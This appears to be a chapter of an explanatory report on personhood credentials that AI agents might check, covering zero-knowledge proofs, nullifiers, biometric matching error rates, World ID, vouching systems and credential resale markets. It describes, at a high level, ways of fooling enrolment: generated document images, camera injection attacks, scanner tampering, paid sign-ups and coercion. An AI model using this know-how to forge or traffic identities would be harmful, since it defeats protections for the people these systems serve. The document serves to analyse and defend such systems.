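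Digital credentials are much easier to copy than physical ones. If the issuer gave everyone the same file, showing it would not reveal who the holder was, but a thief or dishonest holder could give copies to any number of bots, and no verifier could tell the copies apart. A useful credential therefore has to look the same as everyone else's when shown, but still let verifiers detect a holder who tries to count as more than one person.

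Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. The credential limit means that an issuer gives each person at most one credential. The issuer checks at enrolment whether the person already has one, and it makes credentials expire or re-examines their holders so that a stolen or sold credential doesn't work forever. Unlinkable pseudonymity means that the holder uses a different pseudonym for each service, and neither the issuer nor the services can connect these pseudonyms, even by pooling their records. The two requirements are hard to meet together because it is hard to limit each person to one credential without recognising them.

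### From enrolment to the agent's check

The standard way to satisfy both relies on a hash function, a public calculation $H$ that turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, but nobody knows a practical way to work back to the input, or to find two inputs that give the same number. Adler and colleagues sketch the construction, and Semaphore's *Circuits* documents a working version from an open-source protocol for anonymous voting and messaging. (Semaphore derives a public key from the secret before hashing it, a step that the formulas here leave out.)

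Suppose that Ana, a customer of the bank in the earlier example, wants its agent to move her savings.

1. **Enrolment.** Ana's phone picks a long random secret $s$ and computes a commitment $C = H(s)$. She gives the issuer $C$, along with whatever evidence it requires that she is a person who has not enrolled before. The secret stays on her phone.
2. **Issuance.** The issuer adds $C$ to its list of enrolled people. It condenses the list into a single number, the root $R$, and publishes it.
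3. **Challenge.** When Ana makes her request, the agent's software sends her phone a random number $n$ that it has never used before. It also sends a context $c$, in this case the name of the bank's service.
4. **Proof.** The phone computes a nullifier $N = H(s, c)$, which will be Ana's pseudonym at the bank. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof that $N$ comes from a secret on the issuer's list, and ties the proof to $n$.
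5. **Check.** The agent's software verifies the proof using $R$, $c$, $N$ and $n$, and looks up $N$ in its records.

If the proof is valid, the agent knows that whoever sent it has an enrolled secret and goes by $N$ at this bank. The proof does not reveal $s$, $C$ or Ana's name. Her bank already knows her name, but an online forum would not. The issuer cannot calculate $N$, because it never had $s$. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) take the same precaution in *BioBind*, using a scheme based on face recognition in which the enrolment station receives only a hash of the holder's secret.

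### Finding one person among 16.8 million

The issuer condenses its list with a Merkle tree. Suppose it has enrolled $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) people. It puts their commitments in a row and hashes them in pairs, which leaves 8,388,608 numbers. It then hashes those in pairs and repeats the process until, after 24 rounds, only the root $R$ remains. Changing any commitment would change $R$.

To show that $C$ is in the row, Ana's phone needs only the number that $C$, or the hash built on it, was paired with in each round. Call these partners $p_1$ to $p_{24}$. Start with $h_0 = C$ and calculate, for each round $i$,

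$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, p_i)$ or $h_i = H(p_i, h_{i-1})$,

depending on whether the partner stands to the right or the left. If $h_{24} = R$, then $C$ is on the list. With hashes of 32 bytes, the 24 partners take up 768 bytes, while the full list takes up about 537 megabytes. Doubling the number of people adds only one step, so a path of 33 steps would be enough for everyone alive.

Sending the path to the agent would give Ana away, because the 24 left or right turns spell out her position in the row. Her phone therefore keeps the path private and proves this statement about it:

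"I know an $s$ and a path such that $H(s)$ leads to $R$, and $H(s, c) = N$."

Checking the statement directly would take 26 hashes: one for the commitment, 24 for the path and one for the nullifier. Someone who had not enrolled would have to break the hash function to find a secret and a path that ended at $R$. As far as the agent can tell from the proof, Ana could be any of the 16,777,216 people on the list. If a new issuer had enrolled only 200 people, she would be one of 200, so early users get much less privacy.

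### How a proof can hide what it proves

Garg and Montgomery's *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Decentralized Trust Graph* lists three properties that a zero-knowledge proof needs. An honest prover almost always convinces the verifier (completeness), a cheating prover almost never does (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing about the prover's secret (zero knowledge). A simple proof that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows how one proof can have all three.

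Say that Ana's phone knows a secret number $x$, and everyone knows $y = g^x$. The calculation uses a special arithmetic in which nobody can practically get from $y$ back to $x$. The phone picks a random number $r$ and sends $t = g^r$. The verifier replies with a random challenge $e$. The phone answers with $z = r + ex$, and the verifier checks that

$g^z = t \cdot y^e$.

An honest phone always passes, because $g^{r+ex} = g^r \cdot (g^x)^e$. If a cheat could answer two different challenges, $e$ and $e'$, after sending the same $t$, they could calculate the secret $x = (z - z')/(e - e')$ from the two answers. Anyone who doesn't know $x$ can therefore prepare for at most one challenge, and there are far too many possible challenges to guess which one will come.

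The exchange also reveals nothing about $x$. Someone who does not know $x$ can fake a record of the exchange by choosing $z$ and $e$ first and then calculating $t = g^z / y^e$. The fake looks just like a real record, so a real record cannot help anyone find $x$.

Proving membership of a list works on similar principles but takes more work. Software rewrites the 26 hashes as many simple equations, which cryptographers call a circuit, and proves that the phone holds numbers that satisfy them all. Wang, Wu and Zhang's circuit, which also compares a fresh image of the holder's face with the enrolled one, has 31,445 equations. Their prototype took about two seconds to prove a match.

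### Why a copied proof fails

In most current systems, the phone sends the whole proof at once instead of waiting for a challenge halfway through. Often the phone calculates the challenge $e$ itself, as a hash of $t$ and everything else the proof should depend on, including the agent's random number $n$. Semaphore instead puts the message, which here includes $n$, into a throwaway calculation inside the circuit. With either method, changing $n$ makes the proof invalid.

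An eavesdropper therefore cannot reuse a recorded proof, as with the signed challenge in the opening section. Including the context also stops a dishonest service from using her proof elsewhere. If a dating site forwarded her proof to the bank, the bank's software would find the wrong context and reject the proof. The fresh number does not stop an impostor from passing the challenge to a willing human who answers it at once.

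### Choosing the context

When Ana returns to the bank next month, her phone computes the same $N$, so the agent can recognise her as the same holder. A dating site has a different context, so $H(s, c)$ gives a number that nobody without $s$ can connect to the bank's. Adler and colleagues trace the idea to electronic cash, where a similar code exposes anyone who spends a coin twice. A service could allow each person three accounts instead of one, or refuse a nullifier whose holder has broken its rules.

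How much a nullifier exposes depends entirely on what the designers put into $c$.

| Context | Cheating that a repeated nullifier exposes | Activity that it links |
|---|---|---|
| One context for all services | Two accounts anywhere | Everything the person does with the credential |
| One service | Two accounts at that service | All visits to that service |
| One service for one month | Two accounts in the same month | Visits in that month |
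| One auction | One person bidding as several | Bids in that auction |
| One conversation | Nothing outside the conversation | Nothing outside the conversation |

A separate context for each auction would be enough for the agent from the opening section, which sells an item to bidders who may all be the same person. But the agent would not recognise a bidder it had banned for fraud if they returned for the next auction. With a monthly context, one person can appear as twelve different people over a year. No setting gives both full Sybil resistance and full unlinkability, because recognising a returning person requires linking two of their visits.

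World ID, a system that enrols people by scanning their irises, derives its nullifier from the user, the service and the action. It also has separate, reusable session identifiers. By contrast, Porcelli (2026) points out in *Clear Human Web* that the nullifier in MoLE, a proposed protocol for browsers, depends on the credential and the time period but not on the site. Every site a person visited in that period would therefore receive the same nullifier. The sites could then track the person or, if they jointly accepted each nullifier only once, the person could use only one site per period.

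Ana's phone also has to work out the context itself from the requesting site's verified name. If it accepted any context a site supplied, the dating site could ask for the pseudonym she uses at the bank.

A second issuer would give Ana a second, unrelated pseudonym. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body decides who can prove their humanity. Porcelli gives the resulting limit for a design in which issuer $i$ allows each person $k_i$ identities per period. If a site accepts $m$ issuers, the number of visitors $V$ that one person can pretend to be is

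$V \le k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_m$.

If an agent accepts credentials from five issuers, and each issuer gives each person one credential, the agent may be talking to one person under five names. This risk is tolerable when the aim is to stop a bot farm, but an agent counting votes in a small committee might reasonably accept only one issuer.

A stable pseudonym can also serve as a login key. If the owners of the stolen Instagram accounts had registered nullifiers for those accounts, the hackers' own credentials would have produced different nullifiers, and a support system that compared them would have detected the mismatch. But any login key would have given the same protection, and people often contact support because they have lost the phone that holds the key.

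### Expiry, loss and revocation

An issuer can make credentials expire by publishing a new list each period that omits anyone who has not renewed. To revoke a credential sooner, it can blank out one commitment and publish the new root. Every other holder then needs an updated path, and every agent needs the new root. An agent still using last week's root will accept a credential that the issuer revoked yesterday.

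If Ana reports her phone stolen, the issuer first has to know which commitment is hers. Adler and colleagues note that an issuer can record that an identity number has been used to enrol without recording which credential resulted. This protects Ana's privacy and still stops her from enrolling twice, but it means the issuer cannot find the stolen credential. She could have kept a back-up code or a hardware token to identify it. The issuer could also accept that recovery will sometimes fail and make all credentials expire quickly, so that she waits only until the next renewal. In the meantime, she might use a credential from another issuer.

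A new phone with a new secret gives Ana a new nullifier at every service, so each one will treat her as a new user. A fraudster whom those services have banned can get back in the same way. An issuer that readily replaces lost credentials therefore weakens the blocklists of all the agents that rely on it, but refusing to replace them locks out honest people.

### Signatures and government documents

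Chaum's blind signatures offer an older method that needs no public list. The holder picks a random serial number $m$ and has the issuer sign it unseen. In the signature scheme from the opening section, the issuer has a secret power $P$, and the public power $x$ undoes it. Ana's phone picks a random number $r$ and sends the issuer $m \cdot r^x$. The issuer raises this to its secret power:

$(m \cdot r^x)^P = m^P \cdot r$.

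The phone divides by $r$ and is left with $m^P$, the issuer's signature on $m$. The issuer never saw $m$, because multiplying by $r^x$ disguised it. When Ana shows the signed number to an agent, the agent checks the signature and makes sure nobody has used that number before.

These tokens are simple and quick to check, but each works only once. Cryptography Engineering estimates that most users would need thousands of tokens a day if tokens replaced Google's login cookies. Porcelli's design reduces the number by using one token per session. The issuer gives out a fixed number per period, and they all expire when it changes its signing key, so it needs no list of revoked tokens. But tokens stored on a phone in advance are not tied to a site, so a dishonest site could use a visitor's token elsewhere. A site-specific token would prevent this, but the phone would have to fetch it from the issuer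 during the visit, and the issuer would learn when Ana was visiting a site.

Other systems combine signatures with zero-knowledge proofs. The issuer signs a credential containing a secret that the issuer cannot see, and the holder later proves that they have the signature without revealing it. The credential is reusable, and the secret can be used in a counter that limits the number of uses. Holders don't have to update a path when someone else joins, but revocation needs a separate mechanism.

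A holder can also give a zero-knowledge proof about a document that a government has already signed, so they don't need to enrol separately. EU member states must offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Porcelli describes a scheme called Longfellow that lets a phone prove in under a second that the holder has a valid, unrevoked document tied to that device. Governments would not have to change how they issue the documents.

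These proofs do not reliably prevent one person from being counted many times. The European Commission's specifications for them leave out pseudonyms, so an agent could not distinguish a hundred visitors from one visitor who came a hundred times. Porcelli's tokens are meant to limit this, but the current wallet design lets users delete a pseudonym and get another, along with a new batch of tokens. The proofs may be enough for an agent that only needs to check that a visitor holds a valid document, but they will not be enough for one that runs a poll.

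### Adding the word of other people

Proving that someone is human does not show that they have good character. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of credential so that people can prove they are "real, unique, and reputable". Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which attest to uniqueness and basic attributes. People issue one another relationship credentials, which record reputation and real-world interactions.

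In one of Garg and Montgomery's examples, a cryptographer proves that at least four other people with valid credentials have endorsed him as a cryptographer, without revealing who they are. The personhood credentials stop him from inventing the endorsers. Traditional anonymous credentials cannot do this, according to Garg and Montgomery, presumably because they deal with what an issuer has certified about the holder, while this proof also depends on other people's hidden credentials. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a smaller demonstration, in which Alice gets contributor access to a software project by presenting her personhood credential and a relationship credential from Bob.

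Software projects have good reason to want this. Garg and Montgomery cite the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in which one or more people probably spent years working on the project before planting a backdoor. They suggest that a Linux developer could prove that two chains of at most five acquaintances connect them to Linus Torvalds, with each link signed by someone who has met the next person. Having to meet colleagues in person would probably have made the XZ attack harder. But an attacker who deceived those colleagues would get genuine endorsements and therefore a valid proof.

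Choudhuri and colleagues define security by comparing a real protocol with an "ideal functionality", which is like an imaginary referee who knows everyone's secrets, never makes a mistake and announces only the permitted answers. The protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the referee. The framework covers Sybil resistance, authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts. Roughly, these mean that nobody can count as more people than their credentials allow, that claims about a person must trace back to credentials that somebody really issued, and that observers cannot connect the person's appearances in different places.

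This lets cryptographers prove that a construction behaves like the referee, instead of only testing it against the attacks they can think of. But the referee cannot examine people, so the framework relies on trusted authorities to attest to uniqueness. If an authority has given someone two credentials, even a perfect protocol will count that person twice. The soundness of the zero-knowledge proofs, as Garg and Montgomery define it, holds only against cheats with realistic computing power, and leaves them a negligible chance of success. Some compact proof systems also need public parameters prepared in advance, and anyone who kept the secret numbers used to create them could forge proofs.

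### What the mathematics proves and what rests on the issuer

A personhood credential supports only two of the six claims in the opening table, control and uniqueness. Each depends partly on the mathematics and partly on the issuer.

The cryptographic proof shows that whoever or whatever answered the challenge could use an enrolled secret at that moment. The agent must trust the issuer's claim that a living person enrolled the secret. Neither the issuer nor the proof can show whether that person, a thief or a program is using it now.

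The cryptography ensures that each secret gives only one pseudonym per context, but it relies on the issuer to give each person just one secret. If a corrupt clerk enrolled ten thousand secrets for a bot farm, each would produce a valid proof.

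## How well can issuers hold each person to one credential?

To limit people to one credential each, an issuer has to recognise anyone who comes back for another. It can look them up in government records, compare their body with those it has already scanned, ask existing members to vouch for them, or make everyone turn up at the same time. People can cheat all of these methods with enough money or effort. An agent that relies on the credential needs some idea of how much cheating takes, and whether a cheat has to spend it once or continually.

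| Method | What the issuer relies on | Reported scale | What a second credential takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | A state's records | About 1.45 billion enrolments in India's Aadhaar | A second genuine document, a forgery or a corrupt official |
| Iris scan (World ID) | A trusted scanner and a database of earlier scans | More than 18 million people | A missed match, a tampered scanner or another person's eyes |
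| Vouching (BrightID, Proof of Humanity) | Existing members | No audited count | A member who is willing to lie or easy to fool |
| Simultaneous event or test (pseudonym parties, Idena) | Nobody can be in two places at once | More than 3,800 separate people or groups in Idena in 2022 | Another person to turn up |

### Government documents

States run by far the largest enrolment systems. According to a 2026 review by the conference organiser Proof of Talk, India's identity authority reports about 1.45 billion enrolments in Aadhaar, which uses fingerprints and iris scans as well as paperwork. The EU's digital wallets will also draw on state records. Britain dropped its own digital ID plan in July 2026, after opposition that included a petition with nearly three million signatures.

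A state's records describe legal identities, and one person can have more than one. Someone with two nationalities may legitimately hold two passports, and an issuer that accepts both will count that person twice unless it compares the details in the two passports.

In *Proof-of-Social-Capital*, Mariani and Homoliak (2025) propose a way to compare people's identity details without publishing them. The user's software takes the fields of a signed credential, such as name, address, birth number and place of birth, and hashes them into a single number. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the number came from a genuine credential, and the system rejects any number it already has on file.

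Choosing which fields to hash is difficult. Names and birthplaces rarely change, but if the hash used only those, an outsider could hash the details of likely people and find out who had registered. Mariani and Homoliak's list also includes the credential's issue and expiry dates and its serial number, which makes the hash practically impossible to guess. But a replacement credential has a new serial number and dates, so it gives a different hash, and its holder looks like a new person. Mariani and Homoliak assume that issuers are trustworthy, and the scheme works only if that includes never giving one person two valid credentials. They also note that the certificates in EU identity cards contain only some of the fields the scheme needs.

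### World ID

World, formerly Worldcoin, runs the largest system built specifically to prove that people are human. According to Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, a new user downloads an app and then finds an Orb, a scanner roughly the size of a football. The Orb checks that a living person is in front of it and converts their iris patterns into strings of bits called iris codes. If nobody with matching irises has enrolled, the user receives a World ID. Tools for Humanity, the company behind the Orb, says the device then deletes its data and leaves an encrypted copy on the user's phone. Several parties hold fragments of the iris codes and run the comparison jointly, so no single party needs to see a whole code.

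In April 2026 the company said it had verified nearly 18 million people in 160 countries. Proof of Talk points out that nobody outside the company has audited this figure, and that none of the personhood systems it reviewed has an audited count. The latest figure comes from an investor, Eightco (2026), which reported in late July that Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, or about one in 450 worldwide. World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

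Eightco also reported that more than 39 million people had joined the network, so over half of them had never had their eyes scanned by an Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* described the same gap in April 2025, when World counted 26.1 million World IDs but only 12.35 million "unique humans". World now also offers a "Selfie Check" based on the user's face, as Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports. Only World's Proof of Human requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). An agent counting people must therefore ask specifically for Proof of Human, because a World account could belong to someone whose eyes World has never scanned.

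### How often would an honest newcomer look like a duplicate?

Two scans of the same eye never agree perfectly, so an iris system has to tolerate some difference. It measures the share of bits that differ between the scans' codes, and treats them as a match if this share, called the Hamming distance, is below a threshold. Codes from different eyes nearly always differ in 40% to 50% of their bits, according to *Quick Primer*, a tutorial on the University of Cambridge's website.

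Occasionally two strangers' codes fall below the threshold by chance. This is very unlikely for any one pair, but the system compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If $N$ people have enrolled and each comparison has a false match rate of $f$, the newcomer's expected number of false matches is

$N \times f$.

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

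$1 - (1 - f)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Nf}$.

Suppose that $f$ is one in a billion. With 18 million people enrolled, the expected number is 0.018, and the system would wrongly flag about 1.8% of newcomers. With a billion enrolled, the expected number is 1, and it would flag about 63%. (The other 37% match nobody, while some of those it flags match several people.)

These mistakes also accumulate as the system grows. Enrolling $N$ people takes about $N^2/2$ comparisons, so a system that reached 18 million people at this rate would have flagged about 160,000 honest ones. The first false match would probably come before it had enrolled 40,000. The same effect explains the birthday puzzle, in which a group of just 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday.

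The actual rate depends heavily on the threshold. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, also from Cambridge, gives the odds in the second column below, and the formula above gives the other two.

| Threshold (Hamming distance) | Odds of a false match per comparison | Newcomers flagged with 18 million enrolled | Newcomers flagged with 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
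| 0.33 | 1 in 4 million | 99% | Nearly all |
| 0.32 | 1 in 26 million | 50% | Nearly all |
| 0.31 | 1 in 185 million | 9% | Nearly all |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.5 billion | 1.2% | 49% |
| 0.29 | 1 in 13 billion | 0.14% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold by 0.01 cuts the false match rate by nearly a factor of ten, so issuers can keep false matches rare as a system grows by lowering the threshold slightly.

Good evidence supports rates this low. Daugman (2005), in *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, compared every pair of images in a set of 632,500 from a border-crossing programme in the Middle East. With reasonable thresholds, the false match rate was below 1 in 200 billion. At that rate, a system with a billion people would wrongly flag at most one newcomer in 200. *Quick Primer* reports that NIST, the American standards institute, confirmed the predicted rates in a trillion comparisons.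 However, Daugman tested his own algorithms, so we can't infer the Orb's error rate from his results.

Faces are much less distinctive. Wang, Wu and Zhang, whose BioBind protocol the previous section introduced, tested a public face-recognition model from 2018 on web photographs of celebrities. With only 1,645 people enrolled, the model at its original threshold wrongly flagged 83% of newcomers as already enrolled. The independence formula had predicted 98%, so figures like the 63% above may also be somewhat too high. A newer model and controlled photographs would do better, but World's choice of the iris for checking uniqueness still makes sense.

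### How often would a cheat look like a newcomer?

A stricter match threshold rejects fewer honest newcomers by mistake but makes it easier for someone to enrol twice. In the celebrity test, any threshold strict enough for a database of a million people would have missed more than 60% of returning faces.

Wang, Wu and Zhang also used a database of 98 volunteers who had posed with different expressions, turned their heads or covered part of their faces. They enrolled one neutral picture of each volunteer and treated the others as attempts to enrol again. Among pictures that supervising staff might plausibly accept, the system missed 1.8% of 3,273 attempts. (It is a coincidence that this matches the 1.8% above.)

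The matching threshold allowed one false match in every 10,000 comparisons, so in a database of 18 million, every honest newcomer would match about 1,800 strangers. The volunteers were also following instructions, whereas a real cheat would look for whatever works best.

BioBind's security analysis includes a limit on the chance that a group of cheats gets an extra credential:

$P \le \varepsilon + q \times m$.

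Here $\varepsilon$ covers failures of the cryptography and the trusted devices, $q$ is the number of times the cheats try to enrol, and $m$ is the chance that the matcher misses a returning person. Better cryptography reduces only $\varepsilon$. If $m$ is 1.8%, ten attempts raise the limit to 18%, so the issuer has to restrict attempts. But it cannot count a person's attempts until it can recognise that person, which is the problem it was trying to solve. Wang, Wu and Zhang address this by having staff watch the enrolment station.

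Daugman's results concern different eyes that look alike, so they don't show how often an iris system would miss someone trying to get past it. That rate matters more for a credential meant to stop cheats.

### Tying the uniqueness check to the credential

An issuer can give someone two credentials even if its matcher never makes a mistake. Suppose a person starts two enrolments at the same time. The system compares both scans with the same list, correctly finds that neither is on it, and issues two credentials. Or the computer that maintains the list might drop a new entry without telling anyone, in which case the person can simply come back. Wang, Wu and Zhang reproduced both failures on a simplified model of a published system that compares encrypted biometrics. (They stress that the system's designers had assumed honest enrolment software, so these are conditions a complete protocol has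 to add.)

BioBind prevents these failures by tying the steps together. A trusted enrolment station takes one scan and uses it to produce the data to compare, the entry to store and a commitment for the credential. It also signs a statement that all three belong together. If the list has changed since the comparison, the enrolment stops and the person has to start again. In a test where the same person enrolled twice simultaneously, the second enrolment stopped, and the system recognised the duplicate on the next try. An honest person who enrols at the same moment as someone else also has to try again, but is then accepted.

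The commitment then ties later proofs to the person who enrolled. When Ana, the bank customer from the previous section, uses her credential, a certified device takes a new picture of her face and signs a commitment to it that includes the verifier's challenge. Each face is a list of numbers, $v$ for the enrolled picture and $v'$ for the new one. Her phone proves in zero knowledge that

$\sum_i (v_i - v'_i)^2 \le \tau$,

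where $\tau$ is the largest difference the system accepts. The verifier learns that the faces match without seeing either of them. A thief with her phone would fail this check, because the phone can't substitute an old picture for the one the device has just signed.

World's published design meets some of the conditions that Wang, Wu and Zhang set for enrolment. They report that its 2026 whitepaper describes a trusted scanner combined with a private uniqueness check, and that World stores the same iris fragments it used in a successful check. They could not establish from the published documents whether World ID meets their other conditions, and they did not audit the running service. The uniqueness check is also a joint computation that depends on most of the parties being honest and all of them following the protocol.

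For later proofs, World has a face check that runs on the user's phone. Two draft specifications from August 2026 instead describe running the matching software in an enclave, a sealed-off part of a cloud computer. A zero-knowledge proof then ties the result to the credential and the challenge. The user must send a picture of their face to the enclave and trust the enclave's provider. BioBind avoids this, but needs a certified camera that so far exists only as a software stand-in.

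BioBind is still a prototype. It passed all 45 of its own tests, but these simulated both the enrolment station and the committee that did the comparisons. In one complete run with real photographs, a person enrolled twice and got a second credential. The protocol worked as designed, but the face matcher missed the duplicate.

A list that only grows can also lock out honest people. If BioBind revokes someone's credential, that person cannot enrol again under the same matching model, because the system will recognise them as a duplicate. Deleting the entry would let them enrol again, but it would also let a cheat do so. Several regulators have ordered World to delete iris data, which has the same side effect, because an issuer cannot recognise a returning person whose code it no longer has.

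### Fooling the enrolment check

A cheat can also try to enrol someone who doesn't exist. This is easiest when the issuer checks documents and faces over the internet. In 2024 the news site 404 Media used a service that sold computer-generated pictures of identity documents for 15 dollars, and one of them passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. Proof of Talk notes that NIST's latest identity guidelines, from July 2025, add controls against deepfakes and "injection attacks", in which the cheat bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared video straight into the checking software.

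A picture of a fake document can fool an issuer only if the issuer relies on pictures. Modern passports contain a chip with data that the government has signed, and nobody can forge that signature without the government's key. Schemes such as Longfellow, which the previous section described, check signatures of this kind. A cheat would then have to deceive or bribe an official to get a genuine document in a false name.

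The software around a signature can still be weak. Proof of Talk describes how a security researcher got an EU age-verification app to accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly. The app's zero-knowledge features were not switched on outside a demonstration version. An agent that used a check like this to count visitors could count one person any number of times.

Supervised scanners are harder to fool, since the applicant does not control the camera. The Orb has thermal, infrared and 3D sensors to detect fakes. In 2017 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, fooled a Samsung phone's iris scanner with a picture of the owner's eye. That scanner used infrared but lacked the Orb's thermal and 3D sensors, so this is weak evidence about the Orb. Outsiders cannot fully judge the Orb's defences from its design. Hackaday's *The World ID Orb and the Question of What Defines a Person*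 (2023) found that the Orb's maker had published most of the hardware but not the anti-tamper systems.

Tampering with an Orb could do far more damage than a fake eye, which yields one credential at a time. Each Orb has a chip that signs its results. Someone who controlled that chip could make up iris codes for imaginary people, and the uniqueness check would not stop them, because a made-up code is unlikely to match anybody's. The risk may grow as more organisations keep their own scanners. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that several financial firms will have Orbs in their offices to enrol their employees.

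Enrolment staff and software are another weak point. In 2018 HuffPost India reported that a software patch, on sale for about 2,500 rupees, let unauthorised people run Aadhaar's enrolment program. The Indian authority that runs Aadhaar rejected the report. Even if the report was right, the patch would not have defeated the central comparison of fingerprints and irises, so someone seeking a second credential would still have needed biometrics that the system had not seen. An issuer that checks only documents has no such second check if its staff or software are compromised.

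### Vouching

BrightID and Proof of Humanity use neither officials nor special scanners. BrightID asks its members to connect with people they know, then looks for suspicious patterns in the resulting network. Proof of Humanity asks an applicant for a video of their face, a deposit and an endorsement from an existing member. Anyone who thinks the application is fake or a duplicate can challenge it before a panel of online jurors.

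These systems are cheap to start, but Proof of Talk points out that collusion is also cheap and that members can sell their endorsements. The network analysis is meant to limit the damage. It assumes that a cheat can easily create fake members and connect them to one another, but has to fool or pay a real person for each connection to the honest part of the network. A large cluster with only a few connections to the rest therefore looks suspicious. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, note that such guarantees depend on the shape of the network and may not hold in practice. A remote village or a newly formed club could look much like a cluster of fakes.

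Proof of Humanity's videos are weaker evidence now than when the system started in 2021. Faking a video of a face took some skill then, but a cheat can now generate a face that belongs to nobody, and a juror who searches for duplicates will not find any. The system then relies almost entirely on the endorsement to stop the cheat.

Douceur's argument in the opening section implies that a cheat who controls enough members can endorse new identities with almost no effort. A system can slow this down by limiting endorsements or by penalising members who endorse fake candidates, but penalties work only if someone detects the fakes.

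### Turning up at the same time

Borge and colleagues proposed pseudonym parties, which give each guest one token and need neither biometrics nor records. Parties in different cities have to happen at the same time, or a guest could attend two. The organisers also have to be honest, because they could hand out tokens to people who never came. A cheat who wants a second token has to send someone else, and has to do so again for the next party if the tokens expire.

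Idena, a blockchain project, moved the idea online. Its members log in at the same time and solve short, timed puzzles, so that one person can't finish the test for two accounts. The puzzles are supposed to be hard for software, but the CAPTCHA results in an earlier section suggest they may not stay that way for long. Idena had problems caused by people well before then.

Each Idena account that passed the test earned a reward, sometimes worth as little as 2 to 14 dollars every few weeks. This was enough for some participants to recruit others to take the tests and then control their accounts. By May 2022, 23 people or groups controlled at least 40% of the accounts and collected almost half of the rewards, although they made up less than 0.6% of the network's separate participants. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. Idena had shown fairly well that a human was behind each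 account, but an agent that counted each account as an independent voice would have greatly overestimated how many there were.

### Credentials for sale

Iris scans do not prevent this kind of arrangement either. In May 2023 Worldcoin acknowledged a few hundred suspicious sign-ups in which people were paid to scan their eyes and the resulting World ID went to someone else's app. Sellers in China were reportedly asking about 30 dollars for a World ID. The iris matcher could not detect these sign-ups because each one used a real person with unique irises.

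World may have made selling more attractive by giving new users cryptocurrency, worth roughly 7,000 shillings in Kenya, where the High Court later objected to the payments. Someone who signs up for the money may have little reason to keep the credential. A few hundred cases are a tiny share of World's users, but a company is more likely to notice crude transfers at sign-up than a quiet sale months later.

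Maleki and colleagues offer a useful way to think about such markets. They define $C(s, T)$ as the least an attacker must spend to have the influence of $s$ people for $T$ periods. Suppose that a credential costs $p$ and keeps working indefinitely in the buyer's hands. Then

$C(s, T) = p \times s$,

however long the attack lasts. A thousand credentials at 30 dollars each cost 30,000 dollars, whether the attacker uses them for a week or for five years. The cost per identity per period shrinks towards zero as time passes.

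Suppose instead that each identity needs a real person's effort in every period, at a wage of $w$. Then

$C(s, T) = w \times s \times T$.

At an illustrative 5 dollars a month, a thousand people cost 60,000 dollars in the first year and 300,000 over five years.

Maleki and colleagues prove that the cheaper kind of attack is available whenever an attacker can divide the resource behind the influence, add up the influence it buys, reuse it in later periods and move it between identities. Money and computing hardware have all four properties. The cost stays proportional to both the number of people and the length of time if each unit of influence needs a separate source, nobody can transfer the influence, and none of it carries over to the next period. They place World ID in this second group because each verified human is one source, but only to the extent that people cannot resell or share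 the credential and software cannot generate it. The sales in 2023 show that this condition does not hold automatically.

A cost that grows with time may still be too low. Idena's tests required a person every time, so its identities were expensive in Maleki and colleagues' sense, but a few dollars per account did not stop people from collecting them. If an identity is worth $b$ to the attacker in each period, renting it is profitable whenever $b$ is greater than $w$. A credential that rents for 5 dollars a month might protect a shop's free samples, but it would do little to protect a vote on how to spend a million dollars if a thousand rented identities could swing it.

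### Making a credential harder to pass on

The simplest remedy is expiry, which Adler and colleagues recommend. If a credential lasts six months and renewal requires the holder's own irises, a buyer has to find the seller twice a year and pay whatever the seller then asks. A short lifetime also takes up honest holders' time, because they too must keep returning to an Orb or an office.

Letting people recover lost credentials can also discourage others from buying them. World's April 2026 upgrade replaced credentials tied to one device with accounts that support new keys, several devices and recovery, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. A theft victim can then replace the stolen key. If recovery depends on the holder's body, a seller could also replace the key and take back the credential after selling it, so a sensible buyer would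 pay less. But an account that works on several devices is easier to share with a willing partner than a credential locked inside one phone.

Face checks go further by requiring the holder to be present when the credential is used. On Zoom, World compares a live selfie with the signed picture from enrolment and with the video that other participants see, according to Proof of Talk. World also promises that services will be able to check for "the same verified human" throughout a session, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication but some aren't buying it*. Such a check compares one face with one record, so its error rate does not grow with the number of people enrolled. A face can therefore be good enough for this purpose, even though it is a poor way to find duplicates among millions.

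A working face check would make a stolen phone or a bought file useless on its own. But the rightful holder could still pass each check for a paying customer and then hand over the conversation. The attacker would have to pay for repeated work instead of a single sale, which costs more, and one person can pass only so many checks in a day. Dock's *Inside World ID* reports that World wants credentials to be hard to pass around and any sharing to be an explicit delegation, but a hired holder has no reason to declare the arrangement.

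Coercion is harder still to deal with, because an abusive partner or employer can force someone with the right face, the right phone and a valid credential to pass every check described here. Replacing the key afterwards helps only if the victim gets away from the person forcing them. A valid proof from Ana is therefore no reason for the bank's agent to skip a waiting period or a call back before it moves her savings.

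Face checks also depend on the device that takes the picture. The issuer controls the Orb scanner, but the later selfie usually comes from the holder's own phone. A thief who can feed that phone a generated video of Ana may pass the check without her, unless the verifier has some assurance that the picture came from a real camera.

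## What can device attestation and content provenance add?

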